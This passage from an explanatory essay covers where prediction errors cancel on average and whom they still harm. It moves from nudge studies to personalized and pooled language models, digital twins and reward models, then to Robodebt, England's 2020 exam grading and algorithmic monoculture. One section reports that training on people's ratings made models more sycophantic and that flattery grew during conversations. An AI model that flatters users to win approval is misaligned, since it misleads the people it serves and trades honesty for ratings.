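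They also infer the spread of bias among smokers from differences between the results of separate studies. Allcott and colleagues object that variation between nudges in different settings need not match variation between people exposed to a single nudge, and it did not in their data.

*The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) extends the same team's work to five markets and 1,289 estimates. It finds that nudges still produce larger total gains than taxes or subsidies in only one of the five, cigarettes. The main estimates assume that nudges remove bias completely. The ranking of policies held when the team substituted the partial correction measured by Allcott and colleagues. But the model still assumes that a nudge removes the same share of everyone's bias, and the label experiments call that assumption into question.

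### Identifying a shopper's true preference

The experiments can isolate the loss caused by variation in mistakes because the researchers control the tax or label and observe the same person with and without it. They are less informative about ordinary shopping. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones dropped the 29 percent of people who failed questions about which tax applied. Including them would have lowered average attention under the standard tax from 0.25 to 0.11. Allcott and colleagues say their exact estimates are unlikely to hold outside their experiments, but they expect variation in label effects to matter elsewhere too.

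Each study also needs a standard for what shoppers really want, because it measures their mistakes against that standard. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones use the prices people accept when there is no tax, which is fairly safe because few people have a reason to care whether a dollar goes to the shop or the government. The car experiment relies on people knowing what they would pay if gas were free, so a careless answer to that question looks like bias.

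The standard for drinks is more debatable. A person counts as unbiased if they score as well as a nutritionist on the quiz and never feel that they drink too much. The quiz includes questions such as which type of fat is most common in sunflower oil. Someone who gets these wrong would count as making a mistake even if they know soda is bad for them and like it enough to drink it anyway.

The cigarette study infers the mistake from the nudge's effect, without measuring true preferences separately: if a nudge reduces smoking as much as a tax of $2.25 a pack would, then the smokers who respond must have been overvaluing each pack by $2.25. According to a revised abstract, nudges for cigarettes often still rank above taxes even if they deceive smokers instead of correcting them. But the size of the inferred mistake depends on the assumption that nudges correct people. If a campaign exaggerated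 the dangers of smoking, it would reduce demand further, and by this method smokers would appear to have been more mistaken.

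## Experiments with language models fitted to individual people

The shopping experiments tested how well people's choices reflect their own preferences. Researchers have run comparable tests on language models, checking a model's guess about a person against what that person later says or chooses. Some of these experiments compare one model fitted to many people's data with models fitted to individuals, so they can show whether personalization removes the errors that otherwise cancel only across a population.

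Developers mostly personalize a language model by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting, which most commercial assistants use, places a written description of the user before the conversation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, in this case on data that include the user's past ratings.

### Four models compared blind

In 2023, the PRISM project asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to rate chatbot answers, and collected about 46 ratings per person. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of these people to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

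- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
- The pooled model was the generic model after fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The personalized model learned from the same ratings, but it also learned a short code for each user, which the system adds to the start of that user's messages.
- The prompted model had no extra fine-tuning. Its instructions described the user, either by demographics alone or with a summary of the user's earlier preferences as well.

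The personalized model is partly pooled. It builds each user's code by mixing ten components that all users share, and half the weight in its training goes to predicting choices without using the user's identity.

Each participant held four sessions, one on any topic and one each on their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw answers from four models side by side and picked a favorite. They then talked to each model for at least two minutes, ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription. The last two columns of the table compare each model with the generic one.

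| Model | First choice | Rating | Would pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalized prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from other people's ratings, since the pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalized model's gain in ratings. The gap of 1.5 points between the two models was statistically significant. However, the gaps in first choices and in payments narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the final rankings showed no clear difference.

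Prompting did worse than no personalization, probably because its answers were shorter. The prompted model's opening answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 57 percent higher odds of being the first choice. After adjustment for length, the prompted, pooled and generic models were about equally likely to be the first choice, and the personalized model's odds were 14 percent higher than the generic model's. But if people really want longer answers, this adjustment removes part of a genuine improvement. Kirk and colleagues also used small models and simple prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models, so their result is weak evidence about today's commercial assistants.

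### Who gained from personalization?

In head-to-head comparisons, participants ranked the personalized model above the pooled one 51 percent of the time. That average could mean that everyone was nearly indifferent between the two models, or that half the participants preferred the personalized model 90 percent of the time and the other half only 12 percent of the time. In the second case, personalization would make a large difference to everyone and be bad for half of them.

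The statistical models that Kirk and colleagues fitted allow people to differ in how generously they rate, but not in how much they gain from personalization, so they cannot distinguish these two populations. Repeated choices could distinguish them. People would repeat their preference from an earlier session about 50 percent of the time if everyone were indifferent, and about 80 percent of the time in the divided population. Each participant ranked the language models four times, and the researchers have released the data, so this can be checked.

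Changing tastes are not a good explanation for the small average gap, since 92 percent of participants agreed that the instructions for an ideal AI they had written two years earlier still represented their preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already personalize to some extent, because the topics people raise are a clue to the answers they like, and returning participants may have raised the same topics as before. The sample covers 52 countries but leans toward white, Western and English-speaking people, and a more varied group might gain more from personalization.

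### Simulated users

Testing models on real people is slow, so many researchers use simulated users. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, playing each participant using that person's demographics and self-description. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations. In another, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

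| | Correlation with human results for the group | Picks the person's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | – | 68.8% |
| Chance | – | 25% |

Each of these near-perfect correlations is based on only four models. The simulated users who read real conversations put the pooled model slightly ahead of the personalized one, the reverse of the human result. The 68.8 percent figure is how often a participant's ratings and ranking agreed on the best model. Participants gave both in the same session, so it measures consistency over a few minutes, and consistency might be lower after a month.

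Some of the simulated users' errors canceled on average. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the first model on the list best 44.9 percent of the time and the last one 7.2 percent of the time, while people showed only a slight preference for the last position. The researchers shuffled the order in every trial, so each model benefited about equally and the bias had little effect on the group ranking, though it still affected individual trials. A developer could use these simulated users to find out which model is more popular, but would usually choose the wrong model when using them to pick one for a particular person.

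### How an average answer can pass for knowing a person

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, using detailed information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to over 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a news article.

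The table compares these twins with versions that had less information. Accuracy is 100 percent minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a percentage of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
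| Over 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

A model with no information about any individual was nearly as accurate as the twins, which were 75 percent accurate. The correlation of 0.20 means that the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between people. They were not especially good at predicting averages either. The average twin answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the average human answer, roughly the error expected from surveying only 10 people.

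A predictor can be accurate without any knowledge of individuals. Suppose that on a question with a scale from 0 to 100, half the people answer 10 points above the average and half answer 10 points below it. One predictor guesses the average for everyone. A digital twin guesses 10 points above or below the average for each person and picks the correct side for 60 percent of them, but a constant error raises every guess by 5 points. The last row shows the result when the twin's guesses are randomly reassigned among the people.

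| Predictor | Average distance | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average for everybody | 10 | 90% | none |
| The twin | 11 | 89% | 0.2 |
| The twin's guesses, shuffled | 12.5 | 87.5% | 0 |

The average has the highest accuracy, although it contains no information about any individual. Its errors are +10 for half the people and −10 for the other half, so they average to zero. Shuffling the twin's guesses does not change their mean or spread, so no check on the group's answers as a whole could detect the shuffling.

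*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found this pattern in real data. It compared language models' predictions of people's answers in four datasets with a much simpler predictor, the average answer other participants gave to the same question. The last column is the share of the variation around those averages that the language model explained.

| Dataset | Language model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation explained |
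|---|---|---|---|
| The new digital-twin studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| An earlier survey of the same group | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| A 2016 American election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, which did not see other people's answers to the question. The average can't be used to predict answers to a question that no one has answered yet. Digital twins may therefore still be useful, but a high accuracy score is not evidence that a twin reflects the individual. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none reported how well the average answer would have done.

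This explains why earlier results for the same twins were more favorable. In the earlier survey, the twins predicted people's answers 89 percent as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers some weeks later. Predicting the average answer for everyone scores 92.6 percent on the same measure.

A correlation can mislead in the same way if researchers calculate it across one person's answers to many questions. Most people agree more strongly with some statements than with others, so a model that predicts which statements are popular will seem to follow each person's pattern. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested a wider range of language models on 17 tasks and calculated correlations both across each person's answers and across people on each question. The first type were medium to large. The second were mostly below 0.30, and for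 about half the tasks they were no better than random guessing.

The researchers also tried to correct the twins. In a test of personality questions, they used a sample of human answers to remove each question's average error. This nearly eliminated the differences in average personality scores but hardly changed the correlations across people. Adding the same amount to everyone's prediction doesn't change whose prediction is higher, so the correction made the twins better as a group but not better likenesses of individual people.

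### Are people just inconsistent?

Perhaps nobody could do much better, because people answer partly at random. Ahn and colleagues tested this with 49 questions that the same participants had answered twice, usually about four weeks apart. They divided the variation around each question's average into three parts:

- 38.8 percent was noise, meaning differences that changed between the two occasions.
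- 6.4 percent was a person's stable tendency to give higher or lower answers in general.
- 54.8 percent was stable but specific to the question, as when someone is unusually keen on a carbon tax and unusually cool toward a sugar tax.

An ideal predictor could therefore have explained 61.2 percent of the variation, but the language model explained 5.3 percent, so most of what it missed was predictable. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of the question-specific part of the variation, compared with about 10 percent for the language model.

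In the new digital-twin studies, the language model explained more of the individual variation when it had more information about each person, but still only a small share: 0.1 percent with no personal information, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record. An ordinary statistical model that used the same records, and was also trained on other participants' answers to each question, explained 9.0 percent. The records therefore contain useful information that the language model missed, although learning how to use it may require other people's answers.

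The relevance of the information about a person seems to matter more than its quantity. The language model recovered a sizable part of people's question-specific views on ten questions about support for policies, but almost none on the other questions. Similarly, Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted personality answers nearly as well from a small set of closely related answers as from everything known about the person.

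Fine-tuning the twins on human answers made the spread of their answers more realistic, but the twins became less like the people they represented. The typical spread rose from 63 to 93 percent of the spread in human answers. However, the part of individual variation that the twins recovered at the level of particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and the average distance between their mean answers and the human means more than doubled.

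### Pooling adds bias, and personal data add noise

A pooled model makes the same mistake about a user every time, because that user's tastes differ from the average. A model fitted only to the user's own data avoids this mistake but has little to learn from, so its errors depend on which few ratings it happened to see. If a user's true preference is *d* units from the population's average and each of their *n* ratings has a noise variance of *s*², then the expected squared errors are

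pooled: *d*²

personal: *s*²/*n*

The personal model is better once *n* exceeds *s*²/*d*². These formulas assume enough users to estimate the average precisely. Suppose *s* is 4:

| User's distance from the average | Pooled model's squared error | Ratings at which the personal model draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |

People with ordinary tastes have the least to gain from a personal model and would need to supply the most data to benefit from one. People with unusual tastes benefit after supplying very little. Shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimates toward the group average, is a compromise between a personal model and a shared one, but it can pull exceptional people's estimates too far, as it did with Clemente's batting average.

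With 46 ratings, the number an average PRISM participant supplied, the personal model in this example would be better for anyone more than about 0.6 units from the average. Real preferences are harder to learn because they involve more than one number. If most stable differences between people are specific to a question, as they were in Ahn and colleagues' survey data, then only a handful of 46 ratings spread over many topics may be relevant to any one topic.

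The personal model's errors average to zero only across the different sets of ratings the user might have given. The user gets a model trained on one of those sets, and its error stays fixed until retraining on new ratings corrects it.

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, show that when personal data are scarce, a reward model trained for one user can perform worse than a single model trained on everyone's data. They had a language model write up to 30 versions of a text in a particular user's style, and then had a reward model choose the best. For product reviews, the separate models for each user chose worse texts than the shared model.

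The separate models were slightly better than the pooled one on average. The correlation between a reward model's scores and the true quality of the texts averaged 0.43 for the separate models and 0.40 for the pooled one. But for 25 percent of users, the separate models gave nearly the same score to every text, so they chose almost at random. The pooled model didn't have this problem for any user. The test included only the 20 users with the longest histories, so 25 percent is five people, but users with less data would probably fare no better.

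The pooled model had problems too. For titles of scholarly papers, it chose no better than chance. On 46 percent of requests its scores tended to be higher for worse titles, compared with 37 percent for the separate models. Zhang and He combine the two kinds of failure in one formula for how much users gain, on average, when a reward model picks the best of *N* texts:

gain ≈ (1 − α) × [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|] × σ × *c*√(ln *N*)

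Here α is the share of users for whom the scores are useless, and β is the share of requests on which the scores tend to favor worse texts. The scores' average correlation with true quality is ρ₋ on those requests and ρ₊ on the others. The spread in quality among the texts is σ, and *c* is a constant. The formula's predictions were within 3 percent of the measured results.

Suppose β is 0.2 and ρ₋ is −0.3 for both kinds of reward model. A pooled model with ρ₊ = 0.4 that fails no user completely has a combined factor of 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26. Separate models with ρ₊ = 0.5 that fail a quarter of users have a combined factor of 0.75 × (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.255. The averages are almost equal, but all 20 users gain 0.26 with the pooled model, while 15 gain 0.34 and five gain nothing with separate models.

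Zhang and He propose that each user's reward model also estimate its own uncertainty, so that training gives less weight to examples it cannot predict well. Only this version improved steadily as the number of texts grew. With 30 texts, it achieved between 51 and 84 percent of the possible improvement over random choice on the five tasks. They measured quality mainly by how many words a text shared with what the user had written, so these results do not show whether users would have been happier with the chosen texts.

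### Users with uncommon preferences

Users with unusual preferences have the most to gain from personalization, but they may not benefit from it. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models predict which of two answers a user prefers, a task where random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. It used two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP, and divided users into a majority with common preferences and minorities with rarer ones.

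| Training method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

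VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are all designed for personalization, and Kirk and colleagues used P-RLHF. On Personal-LLM, both VPL and GPO predicted minority users' choices less accurately than standard training did. GPO predicted only 34 percent of those choices correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Its overall accuracy was still 80.6 percent, because minority users made up only about 15 percent of the test.

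Zhao and colleagues explain that even a personalized model is usually trained to minimize its total error across all users' data. Common preferences supply more examples, and more consistent ones, so they dominate what the model learns. The model can treat unusual users differently, but its training does little to make it do so.

Their own method, PAFO, has three main steps:

1. Train a reward model on everyone's data, which will mostly reflect the majority.
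2. Train a further copy on each minority's data, to produce a specialist for that group.
3. Train a single final model to reproduce the majority model's judgments for majority users and the right specialist's judgments for each minority.

The developer needs group labels during training, but the final model works without them. Simply giving minorities' data more weight also produced much of the improvement for them. PAFO did about 2 points better for minorities than this extra weighting on both benchmarks. On DSP, the majority's accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the extra weighting and by less than 0.1 with PAFO.

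Personalization can also harm people by using facts about them too crudely. In 2022, Suriyakumar and co-authors drew attention to groups that get worse predictions after disclosing their attributes. Suppose a clinic's model predicts how many minutes of explanation a patient wants. Four groups of equal size want the amounts shown below. Without personal information, the model predicts the average, 10 minutes, for everybody. If patients disclose their age and sex, it adds a fixed amount for being younger and another for being a woman, but it cannot make a separate adjustment for combinations of the two.

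| Group | Wants | Prediction without attributes | Prediction with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Younger men | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Older women | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Older men | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The average squared error falls from 6 to 4, so the clinic would conclude that asking for age and sex was worthwhile. Younger women benefit, and nothing changes for younger men or older women. But older men, who were getting exactly what they wanted, now get 2 minutes too little because they answered the clinic's questions. The clinic could find this problem by comparing each group's results with and without the attributes, but not by checking the average error, which is zero in both cases.

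### Is a pooled model good enough?

A common objection to personalization is that a pooled model is good enough. The small gap between the two fine-tuned models in Kirk and colleagues' experiment supports this objection, as does the earlier argument that very small errors usually do very little harm. Personalization also has the drawback of using personal data. Participants in the same experiment found it much more acceptable for an AI to learn from their ratings or written instructions (74 out of 100) than from sources such as their demographics, chat history or facial expressions (53 out of 100).

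This is a reasonable defense of pooling for users near the average, but not for everyone, because an average gain of 1.5 points could consist of small gains for everybody or large gains for a few. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, standard training was often worse than a coin toss for minority users.

An operator could start everyone on the pooled model and move a user to a personal model only after it has predicted that user's later choices more accurately than the pooled one. This would have protected the five people whose own reward models gave everything about the same score. With few choices to go on, the operator would sometimes move the wrong people, because some personal models would predict better by luck.

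Neither pooled nor personalized models fix mistakes in the ratings. Kirk and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, grade the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the others on sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 higher on acting like a friend instead of a tool. The comparison combines the pooled and personalized models, so it shows an effect of training on people's ratings, not of personalization specifically.

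Users rated more sycophantic answers higher, by 2.25 points for each extra point of sycophancy when length and the other traits were held constant. If that relationship is causal, the increase in sycophancy would account for about 1 point of the fine-tuned models' advantage of 4 to 6 points. More specific answers would account for about 2 points, so flattery was not the main reason people preferred these models. But because ratings push the models toward flattery for users in general, the error is shared, and collecting ratings from more people would not average it away.

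Sycophancy also tended to grow during a conversation. When the model flattered the user, the user became slightly more flattering in the next message, and the model then became more flattering too. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic as the user became more sycophantic, so a developer who tested only on simulated users could have missed the problem. Personalization might make the problem worse, because a model that learns from one person's ratings can learn how much flattery that person rewards. Such a model may be least helpful to the people who reward flattery most.

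## Records of deployed systems: welfare debts, exam grades and shared errors

In an experiment, researchers can find out what each person really wants and compare it with the prediction. Organizations that rely on predictions often never find out, and outsiders usually get to examine their records only after something has gone badly wrong. An Australian welfare scheme and England's 2020 exam grades are well documented for that reason, so we can't infer from them how often deployed systems do harm. The welfare scheme estimated people's incomes to decide how much support they were due, and the exam system estimated the grades students would have earned, so neither predicted preferences. But in both cases it is possible to trace where the errors canceled and who was affected by the errors that remained.

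### Robodebt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for the benefit agency's staff, explains that when a difference remained unexplained, the agency averaged the tax figure and calculated a debt from it. In effect, it assumed that people had earned the same amount in all 26 fortnights of the year.

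Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost their job and spent the year's other 13 on benefit with no income. Averaging their annual income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. That is A$1,000 too low for each fortnight at work and A$1,000 too high for each fortnight on benefit, so the errors average zero and the annual total of A$26,000 is correct. But only the fortnights on benefit could produce a debt, and in all of those the average overstates the person's income.

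Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. This person was due the full A$500, but someone earning A$1,000 would have been due only A$50. The agency would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850 from a person who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

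Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that Robodebt was unlawful, was in almost this position. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and received a student payment only in the second half.

The errors therefore averaged to zero over a person's year, but not over the fortnights in which that person claimed benefits. People mostly claim when they have little or no work, and a yearly average overstates their income at those times.

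Averaging can also produce errors in the other direction. Under the same simplified rules, someone on benefit all year who alternates between earning nothing and earning A$200 is due A$500 when they earn nothing and A$450 when they earn A$200. Their average income of A$100 would entitle them to A$500 every time, so averaging would suggest that the government owes them A$650 for the year. For someone who alternates between A$200 and A$800, averaging gives the right total.

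If the agency had paid out these false credits as well as demanding the false debts, at least some of the errors would have canceled in its budget. But the scheme was meant to recover overpayments. Services Australia's guide describes averaging only as a way to calculate debts, and the official summary of the later public inquiry doesn't mention credits either. If the agency paid none, the scheme kept the errors that favored the government and dropped the rest, so its totals were biased too.

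Very few of the people affected had stable incomes. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, analyzed government records from 2010 to 2019 for the inquiry and summarized the results on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments, about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment payment, and 5 to 10 percent of those on parenting payments. Of those whose incomes varied, more than 80 percent had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

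People also moved on and off benefits within the year. About 783,000 people were receiving the main unemployment payment at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year. Whiteford points out that governments had encouraged this pattern through more than 20 changes to the law since 1980 that promoted part-time and casual work.

Averaging would have been harmless if the benefit had depended on annual income. According to a reader's comment under Whiteford's article, another Australian payment, the Family Tax Benefit, does depend on annual income, so it makes no difference which fortnights the money arrived in.

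In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission found in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

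Unlike many operators, this one could identify the people it had misjudged, because it had a record of every debt based on averaging. In 2020 it reduced all those debts to zero. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that class action members shared about A$112 million in 2022, and that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered for the new settlement, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average payment should be about A$3,800. Those who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. Refunds cannot undo some of the harm, as The New Daily also reports that people went without food or took their own lives.

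Some of this harm had causes other than averaging. The Royal Commission's report, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, criticizes internal legal advice apparently based on the assumption that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. The government also used outside debt collectors. Nobody ran a parallel scheme with real payslips and the same collection methods, so it is impossible to say how much harm accurate figures would have prevented. Some people with unlawful debts may really have been overpaid, so A$1.73 billion is not a measure of the total error.

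### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government canceled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. It asked for grades that reflected what each student would most likely have achieved, with a national distribution similar to earlier years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, explains its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). (Students take GCSEs at about 16, and A levels, which decide university places, at about 18.)

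1. Teachers gave each student a grade in each subject and ranked the students within each grade.
2. A formula predicted how many of each grade the school would have earned in that subject. It used the school's past results, adjusted for differences between this year's students and earlier ones in previous exams.
3. In all but small classes, students received the predicted grades in order of rank.

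Suppose the formula predicts four A grades at each of two schools, but six students at the first would have earned an A and only two at the second. The formula awards the correct total of eight, but two students at the first school get a B instead of an A, and two at the second get an A instead of a B. Across the country these errors cancel, so a university or employer could still trust that an A was about as rare as usual. The students who lose out are likely to be good students at schools with weaker records. The formula pulls their grades toward their school's past results, just as the estimate for Clemente was pulled toward the league average.

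Ofqual had good reasons not to use the teachers' grades directly. Using them would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. In interviews, almost all teachers said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, and there had been no time to train teachers in a common standard. A student with a cautious teacher would have lost out to an equally good student with a generous one. Ofqual asked for rankings because research shows that teachers are better at comparing students than predicting their grades.

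The exams never took place, so nobody can measure the formula's errors directly. Ofqual tested it on the 2019 results instead. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, the formula placed more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their real result. This was true of only 12 of 22 GCSE subjects, although in English and mathematics the figure was above 99 percent. The A-level tests left out schools with fewer than 10 entries in a subject, where prediction is hardest.

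"Within one grade" is a low standard. A formula that gave everybody a B would meet it for every student who had earned an A, a B or a C. Many university offers also require particular grades, so a student can lose a place because of a one-grade error. Ofqual replies that its accuracy was broadly comparable to the consistency of marking in a normal year. That is a fair defense of the formula's average accuracy, but the students it graded too low had not sat the exam, unlike students who lose marks in a normal year.

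The final A-level grades were within one grade of the teacher's in 96.4 percent of cases. Nearly 40 percent were lower than the teacher's grade, but most of those were lower by a single grade, so this measure counts them as agreement. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias between demographic or socioeconomic groups. The grades could still have been badly wrong for individual members of each group, as can also happen when scores are calibrated within groups.

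If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both the current entry and past data, the formula gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Ofqual said this was because no statistical model can reliably predict results for very small groups. Relying on teachers spared unusual students in small classes from the usual strong shrinkage, but it also left their teachers' optimism in the grades. Two equally good students could therefore get different grades because one was in a class of 6 and the other in a class of 30. Ofqual acknowledges that results in some subjects with many small classes rose sharply.

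The government and Ofqual abandoned the formula within days of the A-level results, after widespread protests. According to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. Under this rule, as under the policy of giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any model, the errors are no longer meant to average zero. No grade was below the teacher's, so at least 13.9 percent of A-level grades must have been A*, almost twice the share in 2019. Students whose teachers had been cautious were again at a disadvantage, and universities had more qualified applicants for the same number of places.

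The protests do not measure the formula's accuracy, because a student could reasonably object to a grade that depended on the results of earlier students at the same school, even if the grade was right. Students could sit exams that autumn, but those who chose to were probably not typical, so their results would not settle how accurate the formula was.

### When several systems fail the same people

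Robodebt and the grading formula each had a monopoly, whereas someone misjudged by a bank or an employer can normally try another. But that helps only if the second one makes different mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can make decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for any one decision-maker than the alternatives.

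Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the effect on individuals, which they call outcome homogenization:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

The denominator is the share of people that every system would fail if the systems' failures were independent. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, both refuse the same 1 percent, and the measure is 1. If all their mistakes fall on the same people, 10 percent cannot get a loan from either bank and the measure is 10, although each bank's error rate is unchanged.

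Bommasani and colleagues used records such as American census surveys to test whether sharing training data increases homogenization. Models trained on the same records generally had more failures in common than models trained on separate samples, even though their error rates were almost identical. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, and in tests on photographs it reduced homogenization. In the census data, the measure of homogenization was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals, so comparing group averages would have missed most of the effect.

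*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same pattern in commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It compared three systems on each of 11 datasets. The table shows five of the datasets. The chance rate is the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, by chance | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
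|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Facial expressions (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 6 |
| Sentiment of text (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Sentiment of text (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

In all 11 datasets, systems failed together more often than they would have by chance. The ratio of the observed rate to the chance rate is highest for the most accurate systems, because three accurate systems would almost never fail together by chance, but far fewer cases are affected. In most of the datasets, switching away from the best system would have helped in only about half of the cases it got wrong.

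Expecting systems to err independently is a strict standard, because some inputs, such as a muffled recording, are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, but they could easily label the photographs of faces that all three systems got wrong. People share mistakes too. When Toups and colleagues compared models with dermatologists on images of skin conditions, the doctors' results overlapped even more than the models' did.

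Improving a system did not necessarily help the people whom every system failed. When one of the three systems improved from one year to the next, cases that both of the others got wrong made up 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected, but only about 10 percent of those it did correct. For example, Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 cases in one dataset between 2020 and 2021, and at least one competitor had already gotten each of them right.

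Language models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

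Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if every firm had ranked people at random. But that comparison doesn't separate shared errors from shared good judgment, because 20 firms with perfect judgment would all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75 percent.

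The same difficulty affects a newer simulation by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*. They had ten open language models choose between pairs of applicants in 76 occupations, and varied the names and graduation dates to suggest different races, genders and ages. The share of applicants excluded by every model rose from 5.6 percent to 17.3 percent after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training also made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so some of the increase probably reflects agreement about who was qualified. But it made them 3.6 percent less likely to choose older applicants. This shift appeared in eight of the ten models, so an older applicant would meet much the same bias at employers that used different models. Exclusion rates after post-training ranged from 12.2 to 21.7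 percent across demographic groups, mainly because of age.

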